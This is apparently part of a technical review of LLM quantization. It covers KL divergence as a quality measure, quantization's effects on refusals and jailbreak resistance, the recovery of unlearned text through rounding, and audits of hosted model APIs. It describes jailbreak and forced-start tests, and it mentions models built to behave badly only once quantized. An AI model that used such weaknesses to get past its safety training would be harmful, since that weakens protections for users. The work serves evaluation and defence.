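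*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent example of why the direction of flips matters. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions. A version with 8-bit floating-point weights and activations flipped 8.7% of the results and left accuracy almost unchanged. A version that instead used 8-bit numbers in the attention computation and its cache flipped 9.0%, but accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. By the formula above, $f$ was about 0.50 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

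### How firm the result is

The near-original groups are too small to show that the true correlation is zero. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral, so KL divergence could still be a moderately good guide.

A few files can also change the estimate. Two of the 17 near-original Qwen versions come from ByteShape, and excluding them changes the correlation based on published scores from 0.00 to about −0.28, which is still not significant. None of the 16 near-original Devstral versions comes from ByteShape.

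The cutoff is a more serious problem because Nikolić and colleagues chose it so that the correlation below it would not be significant, which makes the main result partly circular. Their second analysis avoids this by selecting versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, whatever their KL divergence. The correlation was −0.07 across the 18 Qwen versions selected and −0.23 across the 22 Devstral versions, and neither was significant.

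This selection also introduces a bias, because removing every version with a low score removes cases where a high KL divergence correctly signalled damage. When the researchers allowed larger losses, the expected correlation returned, becoming significant for Devstral at a loss of 2% (−0.41) and for Qwen at 2.5% (−0.55). There is therefore good evidence that KL divergence separates damaged versions from the rest and that it ranks near-original versions unreliably, but the evidence doesn't show that this ranking contains no information.

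Other work is consistent with these results. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to six models. Accuracy stayed at its original level while KL divergence was below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly. *QDA* (2026) reports that KL divergence put 82% of pairs of quantized models in the same order as accuracy did, compared with 73% for layer-by-layer error and 50% for guessing. These overall percentages don't show how well KL divergence orders pairs with nearly equal scores.

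### The best score or the closest copy

*G²PTQ* defends KL divergence as more reliable than task scores, which are noisy and may barely change when a model is quantized to 4 bits. The disagreement is partly about whether users want the model with the best scores or the one closest to the original, as with the two 4-bit versions of Gemma 3.

The 69-model study supports using KL divergence to find the closest copy of the original model, especially for Qwen, where it closely tracked the number of disagreements. For this purpose, even an improvement counts as a change. Finding the version that solves the most coding problems still requires testing on coding problems.

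### Ranking layers by sensitivity

Engineers also use KL divergence to decide which layers of a model need more bits. They quantize one layer, leave the others unchanged, and measure how much the model's output changes. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (Kong, Pandey et al., April 2026) compared four measures for choosing those layers on six models. All six used state-space layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text, and some also used attention.

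The layers were ranked by how much perplexity rose when each was quantized to 8 bits. Kendall's tau shows how well each measure reproduced that ranking. It is the share of layer pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

| Measure | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---:|
| KL divergence from quantized to original, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$ | 0.79 |
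| Size of the logits relative to their error | 0.71 |
| Change in cross-entropy | −0.06 |
| KL divergence from original to quantized, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ | −0.13 |

The best measure is KL divergence taken in the reverse of the usual direction. Kong and colleagues explain that it penalises the quantized model for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the original model. It outperformed the logit-based measure on four of the six models.

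The gap between the two directions is suspicious. For small changes, both directions of KL divergence give nearly equal values. When probabilities change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), one gives 0.023 and the other 0.024. Rounding a single layer to 8 bits is usually a small change, so both should rank the layers in almost the same order. The paper's proof also links perplexity to the direction that failed in the experiment. The cross-entropy result is odd too, because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so the two must give the same ranking on the same text. An error in the calculations or labels could explain all of these problems.

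In Mamba-130M, rounding all the selected layers to 8 bits raised perplexity from 21.59 to 25.32. Using the winning measure to choose each layer's precision instead kept perplexity at 21.61 and increased the file size only from 126 to 136 megabytes. The measure therefore found the sensitive layers, but the usual direction of KL divergence might have found them too.

### Negative KL divergence

KL divergence is never negative, but a program can return a negative value when two distributions are very close. The calculation adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so rounding errors in the terms can be larger than the true sum.

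Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the quantized model gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The two terms of the KL divergence are about −0.000999 and 0.001001, which add up to 0.000002. Near these values, half precision (16-bit) can store logarithms only in steps of about 0.0005. With the logarithms rounded to those steps, the terms become −0.00122 and 0.00098, which add up to −0.00024.

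Yang, Tang and colleagues (November 2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how much this matters in practice. They tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on quantized copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2.

With the whole model at 8 bits, PyTorch's standard function, run in half precision, underestimated the average KL divergence by 19.0% for GPTQ and 4.4% for round-to-nearest. With only one layer quantized at a time, the true values were just 0.000036 to 0.00026. The function returned a negative average for 24 of the 28 layers and ranked 19 of the 378 layer pairs in the wrong order. Another setting gave zero for every layer.

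Yang and colleagues computed KL divergence directly from the logits, with higher precision inside the calculation, and got the correct order for every pair. Replacing negative values with zero doesn't correct the positive values, which can also be wrong. Repairing the KL function isn't enough if its inputs are already rounded probabilities.

The most common PyTorch setting still selected the right layers to protect, despite the 19 misordered pairs. With a different function and 16-bit format, four of the eight layers selected for protection were wrong, and the resulting model's true KL divergence was 9.8% higher. Numerical errors might also have contributed to Kong and colleagues' odd result, since they too quantized single layers to 8 bits.

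### A sound measurement protocol

A KL measurement is easiest to interpret if the evaluator does the following:

1. Compare each version with the same original, on the same tokens. Run the quantized model in the software that will serve it, as *QDA* does, so that the result includes errors from that software.
2. Use text that resembles the intended use and played no part in calibration. Report its source, the number of tokens and the context length.
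3. Compute KL divergence from logits in at least 32-bit arithmetic, and state its direction. Treat negative averages as a warning rather than setting them to zero.
4. Compare the original with itself to find the smallest difference the procedure can detect. In llama.cpp's published results for Llama 3 8B, this gave 0.00055, because the tool stores the original's logits in 16 bits. The value for Q8_0 was only 0.0014.
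5. Rebuild a version with different calibration text of the same kind. In *QDA*, this changed KL divergence by 0.5% to 1.6%, so a 1% advantage between two methods may mean nothing.
6. Report high percentiles and top-token agreement as well as the average, which can hide rare large changes.

These steps show how close a version is to the original. To find the best-scoring version, the evaluator also has to run benchmarks and compare the results question by question. Kübler and colleagues recommend a form of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If neither model is better, each is equally likely to be the one that got such a question right.

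Suppose a quantized model loses 30 answers and gains 20 on a 500-question test. Accuracy falls by two percentage points, but a split at least this bad would happen by chance about 10% of the time. With 300 losses and 200 gains on 5,000 questions, the chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a test needs about 4,000 questions to bring the standard error of the accuracy difference down to half a percentage point.

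The evaluator should also run the original model twice. Kübler and colleagues found that repeating a test flipped 1.3% of results, and that changing the software or hardware flipped up to 2.8%.

Time limits can distort a comparison even more. Schwartz (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, tested versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 500 programming tasks. The 8-bit version solved 40.4% and the 16-bit version 36.2%, but the 16-bit version timed out on 275 tasks, compared with 11 for the 8-bit version. Schwartz suspected that running too many agents at once had caused some of the timeouts and planned to repeat the test with fewer.

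## Safety behaviour after quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and usually test those refusals on the original, unquantized model. Many people then run a 4-bit copy that someone else made and tested only for perplexity or benchmark scores. Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply, so a small change in the probabilities of those tokens can change the whole response.

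### Refusals in 45 quantized versions

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good quality scores can replace safety tests. It covered 45 quantized versions of six models with 1 to 7 billion weights: 34 llama.cpp files from Q2_K to Q8_0, five AWQ versions and six GPTQ versions. Each version was given 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), truthfulness and social bias.

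The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a response with a reference text. Kadadekar looked for versions whose quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10. Nine versions met both criteria, and the last version in the table narrowly missed them.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
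| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The refusal figures in the table appear to come from a program that searches for refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had an AI model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the responses. By Gemma's labels, refusals changed by as much as 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, so the large losses don't depend on the phrase search. For Q3_K_S, however, the largest change by Gemma's labels was 8.2 points, too small to meet the definition. In the llama.cpp formats from Q4_K_M upwards, no change exceeded 2.7 points. A second AI judge agreed with Gemma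 on 89.9% of 11,470 responses, but no person checked the labels.

The largest losses warrant caution for two reasons. Rounding a small model to 4 bits is unlikely to improve its answers by 8 points, so the higher BERTScore may reflect a change in style or length. The AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in different software from the llama.cpp files, and the paper doesn't report whether an original model refuses equally often in both. If the programs formatted chat prompts differently, that could explain part of the losses.

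Kadadekar also compared quality and safety measures in 36 pairings across six models. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Unrelated measures would usually produce this mix, since all six models would share the same sign only about 3% of the time. The result suggests that quality is a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another. The study did not measure perplexity or KL divergence.

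### Opposite shifts in two small models

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main quantized versions used round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights, at 4.5 bits per weight. An AI judge decided whether each reply did what the request asked.

Kaya used two settings. In the "forced start", the evaluator supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. In the "free start", the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote each reply from the beginning.

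Even 8-bit rounding, which hardly affected the models' likelihood, changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of forced-start replies. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Kaya therefore compared overall rates rather than individual replies.

| Change at 4 bits (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
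| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

A positive number means the quantized model complied more often. Only two changes were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often after a forced start (95% interval +2.8 to +9.8), and Llama-3.2-3B complied less often after a free start (−14.0 to −6.2).

The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Kaya also hand-labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies across the three models, without seeing which model version wrote each one. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels gave an increase of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Replies stopped at 128 tokens, and the AI judge often missed harm when a reply had begun to comply just before the limit.

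After quantization, the Llama model refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as before, but it refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it did not simply become safer. That comparison was exploratory and used 210 prompts.

Perplexity would not have predicted either shift. Kaya measured each version's perplexity on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. It rose by 4% for the 4-bit Llama, the smallest increase among the three models, yet Llama had the largest shift. It rose by 30% for an MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B, which had no significant shift after a forced start.

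### Other errors of the same size

A 4-bit model might refuse less simply because its weights have moved, in which case any other change of the same size would have a similar effect. To test this, Kaya used matched perturbations, changes to the weights that are as large as the rounding error but have a different pattern. For the first four weights in the round-to-nearest example, they might look like this:

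| Version | Changes to the four weights |
|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −0.02, 0, +0.01, −0.01 |
| Mirror image | +0.02, 0, −0.01, +0.01 |
| Shuffled | +0.01, −0.02, −0.01, 0 |
| Half-size | −0.01, 0, +0.005, −0.005 |

The first three versions have the same squared weight error, 0.0006. For each of the two models that had shifted, Kaya built one mirror-image version, three shuffled versions, and three versions with normally distributed noise scaled to match the error in each row of weights. Kaya also built versions with half and twice the real error.

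If the size of the error alone caused the shift, the mirror image and the random versions should have moved the model in the same direction as real rounding. If the pattern of the error caused it, the mirror image should have moved the model in the opposite direction, and the shifts from the random versions should have averaged about zero.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
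|---|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The results fit the second explanation. Neither mirror-image result is significant alone, but both differ clearly from the result for real rounding. Kaya concluded that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. The size of the weight error cannot predict the shift, because versions with equally large errors moved Llama by anywhere from −10.3 to +6.5 points.

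This doesn't show that rounding has a different kind of effect from random noise. The shifts in the six random Llama versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the real shift of −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. The Qwen2.5-3B shift stands out more, at nearly three standard deviations. But Kaya ran the full set of controls only where quantization had already produced a shift, which makes the real error more likely to look exceptional. Kaya ran four controls on Qwen3-4B, which had not shifted after a forced start, and none moved compliance by more than 1.1 points. Six random versions are also too few to show how often noise alone would cause such a large shift.

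The half-size error raised Llama's perplexity by only 0.5%, but its compliance rate fell by 5.8 percentage points. No quantization program produces this version of the model, but the result shows that refusal rates can change even when perplexity barely changes.

Other 4-bit formats gave different results. AWQ reproduced the Qwen2.5-3B shift (+4.8 points) but not the Llama shift (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, which agrees with the small changes Kadadekar found for that format.

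Measurements inside the model don't reliably show whether quantization has changed its refusal behaviour. Refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the hidden state. Kadadekar found that this direction stayed nearly the same in all the AWQ and GPTQ versions, whether or not refusals had collapsed. In Kaya's experiments, the rounding error moved the hidden state along the refusal direction, as expected, but so did several changes that didn't affect behaviour.

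### Why studies disagree

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites evidence that strong quantization makes models easier to jailbreak, while moderate quantization may make them harder to jailbreak. Another study it reviews found that quantized models were more resistant to attacks developed on other models but more vulnerable to direct attacks. A third found that LLaMA 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits and above.

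Part of the disagreement comes from the language of the prompts. Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of responses that an AI judge classed as safe.

| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| LLM.int8() | 83.1% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
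| AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| LLM.int8() | 88.1% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

Quantizing the Qwen model to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its score by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic, but an English test would have found almost no change. The judge put nonsensical replies in a separate category, so a lower share of safe replies doesn't always mean more harmful ones. In the table, 8-bit quantization generally changed the scores less than 4-bit did.

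The measured effect of quantization on safety also depends on the type of test. GPTQ lowered Llama's accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, from 76.5% to 34.7%. But on Do-Not-Answer, where the model writes its own replies to harmful requests, the share of harmful replies rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

Quantization can also make a small model's replies incoherent, which distorts its safety scores. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 450 unsafe requests. With plain 4-bit weights, the share of requests that the AI judge counted as fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, while the share of highly repetitive, incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%. Some of the replies counted as fulfilling a request probably neither refused nor helped.

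In the larger Qwen3-4B, which stayed coherent, compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. Compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with plain 4-bit weights but fell to 11.0% with AWQ. Each figure comes from 300 prompts, so only the increase in deception is clearly larger than sampling error.

Truthfulness changed less in these tests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on it was 51.5% before quantization and between 50.3% and 51.9% afterwards. The test is multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure whether the model's own writing stayed equally accurate.

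The evidence on fairness is mixed, and most of the changes are small. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization tends to make models less fair, but their Qwen model often improved. On 1,676 pairs of English sentences, the original Llama model preferred the more stereotypical sentence 65.1% of the time, and its five quantized versions ranged from 64.3% to 66.1%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so this test shows no clear change.

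### How rounding can undo unlearning

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget private or copyrighted text, a process called unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can bring the text back. They argue that this happens because unlearning makes very small edits to the weights, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, and rounding erases many of those edits.

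Suppose unlearning lowers the first weight in the round-to-nearest example from 0.12 to 0.11. This change of 0.01 is smaller than the 4-bit step of 0.05, but larger than the step of about 0.0028 on an 8-bit grid over the same range.

| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unquantized | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| 8-bit | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| 4-bit | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At 4 bits, the original and edited weights both round to 0.10, so the edit disappears. Some edits survive. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, an edit of 0.01 pushes one weight in five across a rounding boundary. That weight moves by a whole step of 0.05, five times the size of the edit, while the other four don't move.

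Zhang and colleagues trained models on BBC news articles and then used several methods to make them forget some of the articles. The table shows how closely a model's continuation matches an article it was meant to forget, with lower scores meaning less memorization. Both unlearning methods in the table also trained the model on articles it was supposed to remember.

| Model | Unquantized | 8-bit | 4-bit |
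|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Gradient ascent (raises the loss on the articles) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Negative preference optimization (treats the articles as bad answers) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
| Never trained on the forgotten articles | 20.8 | – | 18.5 |

At 4 bits, the model trained to forget the articles with negative preference optimization reproduced them almost as well as a 4-bit model without unlearning. Across the unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after 4-bit rounding. AWQ and GPTQ gave similar results to round-to-nearest.

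Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and found that its forgetting broke down much faster than its other knowledge. Under this explanation, forgetting works only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, so any error about as large as quantization error could undo it, whether or not it restores the old weights. Both explanations may be partly right, and Kaya's matched perturbations could be used to distinguish them.

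Making larger weight changes during unlearning can help prevent quantization from restoring the forgotten text. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most relevant to that text. For negative preference optimization on the Harry Potter novels, this reduced the 4-bit model's memorization score from 66.0 to 0.0. However, the model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2, and the method was sensitive to its settings.

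Later unlearning methods use similar ideas. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) makes larger edits to the weights but restricts them to a small set of directions. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the edits in selected layers so that more weights cross a rounding boundary. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after 4-bit quantization. A 4-bit model never trained on those articles scored higher, at 35.4, so quantization doesn't always undo unlearning.

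Attackers can exploit the same gap deliberately, by releasing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

### Safety-aware quantization

Layer output error treats a change that weakens a refusal like any other change of the same size. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a term for safety. Their method, CAQ, uses two references: the chat model and the pretrained model from which its developers made it. It adjusts the transformations applied before rounding to minimise

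$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,\hat p) \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{pretrained}}\,\|\,\hat p).$$

The first term pulls the quantized model's probabilities $\hat p$ towards the chat model's, and the second pushes them away from the pretrained model's with strength $\alpha = 0.75$. CAQ computes the first term on the chat model's 500 most likely tokens and the second on the 500 tokens where the chat and pretrained models differ most. When the second term was not restricted to those tokens, perplexity exploded at $\alpha = 1$.

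Wee and colleagues compared four objectives on Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and activations, using the same transformations and rounding method each time.

| Version | Output error | WikiText-2 perplexity | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chat model | – | 7.23 | 62.6% |
| Minimise output error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 57.2% |
| Minimise KL divergence | 0.449 | 8.28 | 58.0% |
| Minimise KL divergence on the most likely tokens only | 0.457 | 8.29 | 57.5% |
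| CAQ | 0.456 | 8.41 | 60.1% |

CAQ had the best safety score despite the highest perplexity of the four and nearly the highest output error. Some of its advantage may come from tuning, because Wee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the number of tokens partly by SafetyBench scores on this same model. Other values of $\alpha$ gave 58.1% to 59.0%. On Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, CAQ beat the best competing method by only 0.8 and 0.3 points. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

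Another approach leaves the weights that matter most for safety unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how strongly it affects fairness and safety losses, and subtract a score for its effect on general text. They keep the top 60% at 16 bits and round the rest with AWQ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe responses to harmful Korean requests was 66.1% with this method, compared with 9.6% for ordinary AWQ and 15.2% for the original model.

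Protecting weights does not easily explain such a large gain over the original model, because every weight in the new model is either an original weight or a rounded one. The mixture may have changed the model's behaviour in Korean in some other way. It also needs a lot of storage. Keeping 60% of weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 takes about 11.2 bits per weight, before counting scales and a record of which weights were kept at 16 bits. An ordinary 8-bit version is smaller, and in these tests it usually stayed close to the original.

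Keeping 20% of the weights takes about 6.4 bits per weight. At that setting, 4.8% of replies on Do-Not-Answer were harmful, compared with 6.1% for the original model, but SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

Developers can also use quantization to repair a model whose refusals have weakened during later fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (2026) does both in one step and reports that this takes less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card.

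## Checking a served model whose precision is unknown

Many people use open models through a company's service because the hardware is too expensive to own. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smallest recommended set-up for 8-bit Kimi K2 at full context length has 16 GPUs. The service returns text under the model's name, but the text doesn't prove which weights produced it or at what precision. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some providers may serve 8-bit or smaller versions without saying so.

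Measuring weight error or layer output error requires the model's weights, and measuring KL divergence requires token probabilities, which most services don't return. An outside evaluator usually has only the text the model generates.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of samples could come from the same distribution. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the service and to a local copy of the released weights, collects several replies to each, and measures how far apart the two sets are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

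$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\tilde y,\tilde y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,\tilde y)].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two reference replies to the same prompt, $\tilde y$ and $\tilde y'$ are two replies from the service, and $k$ counts the positions where two replies have the same token. If the models are the same, replies from different sources match as often as replies from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

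For example, the original model's probabilities at one position might be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the quantized model's (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). At that position, two replies from the original match 46% of the time, two from the quantized model match 42% of the time, and one from each match 43% of the time. The MMD is 0.46 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.02.

This measure uses only the token frequencies at each position. If one model answers "hot tea" half the time and "iced coffee" the other half, and another model splits evenly between "hot coffee" and "iced tea", the MMD is zero, although the two never give the same answer.

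Two samples from the same model differ a little by chance. To control false alarms, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference alone and flagged a service only if its MMD exceeded that of about 95% of those pairs.

The table shows how often the test flagged different versions, based on 10 replies to each of 25 prompts. Each prompt was a request to continue a Wikipedia passage, and the replies had at most 50 tokens.

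| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | Unquantized (false alarms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 93% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 89% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 12% | 6% |

The number of replies needed therefore depends heavily on the model. It also rises when the service doesn't return tokens and the evaluator has to compare characters instead. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters in 250 replies detected the 4-bit version 38% of the time and the 8-bit version 30%. With 1,250 replies, the rates were 100% and 96%.

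These 4-bit versions may have been unusually easy to detect. The two 4-bit Llama 8B models solved none of 20 coding problems, and the 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B wrote nonsense such as long runs of exclamation marks. Detecting a better 4-bit copy would probably take more replies.

### Auditing 31 Llama services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Most audits cost less than a dollar.

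Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two of four at Groq and one of four at Fireworks. Together AI's four endpoints all passed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded the company, but the paper states that no provider saw the work before its release.

Passing the audit's test doesn't show that a model is unquantized. Under the audit's stricter rules, the test always detected the 4-bit versions, but it detected the 8-bit versions of the two 8B models only 0% and 12% of the time. Together AI was the only provider that disclosed quantization at the time.

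Failing the audit doesn't show that a model is quantized or worse, either. Perplexity's replies were unusually similar to each other, which could result from different sampling settings. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B failed on coding prompts but solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. The 16-bit reference, which the audit also treated as acceptable, solved 39%, so accuracy on these 20 problems is a poor guide to precision.

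### Newer tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The evaluator generates 100 replies to each prompt with a local reference model, then scores these replies and the service's by how highly the reference model ranks their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores. A statistical test checks whether the service's positions across 100 prompts are spread evenly.

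Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some requests to a quantized model. Averaged over all possible shares of requests sent to that model, the test detected 4-bit versions of three models 39% to 64% of the time, but 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time.

Both tests can lose their power when the evaluator allows for normal differences between honest providers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calibrated several tests on 16 to 19 acceptable configurations that differed in sampling settings, system prompts and precision. With 200 requests, neither earlier test ever detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with a different model.

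API-TAIL first finds the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens) that best fits all the replies together, then counts the replies that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and false alarms stayed below 7% on 26 ordinary endpoints. But the method treats 8-bit and some 4-bit weights as acceptable, so it tests for a different model rather than for quantization. On short replies, it almost never flagged endpoints that openly used 4-bit floating-point weights.

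How well a check works also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. Signs of the 4-bit version appeared in 42% of queries using a prompt with many plausible answers, but in only 6% using a more predictable prompt, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

A single reply reveals very little about the precision of the model that wrote it. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) fed answers from 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model back into the 16-bit version and found no robust trace of the source's precision in the 16-bit version's hidden states. This result is compatible with the successful tests, which pool hundreds of replies.

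Wu and colleagues instead send 12 short prompts many times each, count how often a service gives each possible one-token answer, and estimate the KL divergence from the official model's probabilities. The divergence was about zero for DeepSeek's own service and between 0.12 and 0.57 for six other services offering the same model. The only one of the six labelled as 8-bit had the lowest divergence, so a large divergence doesn't necessarily mean low precision. Divergence also had little relationship with accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

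Other methods look for changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints that return probabilities. Two providers declined to give details when asked. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only text output. It uses prompts on which the model's top tokens are nearly tied, so a small change in the model alters its answers, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. Neither method can show whether the service was already quantized when monitoring began.

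### Tool calls in Kimi K2

After users reported that Kimi K2 handled tools differently from one provider to another, its developer, Moonshot AI, created the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those of the official service.

The first measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. If the official service calls one on $A$ requests, the other service on $B$, and both on $C$, the score is

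$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{A+B}.$$

The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required format. The table shows some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested that November. vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs for serving models.

| Service | $F_1$ | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
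| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang | at least 80% | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together AI | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of the official service don't fully match each other either. Their $F_1$ averaged 84%, with a minimum of 82.7%, so Moonshot AI accepts any score above 80%. By this standard, Groq and Nebius clearly differed from the official service, but the test can't identify the cause.

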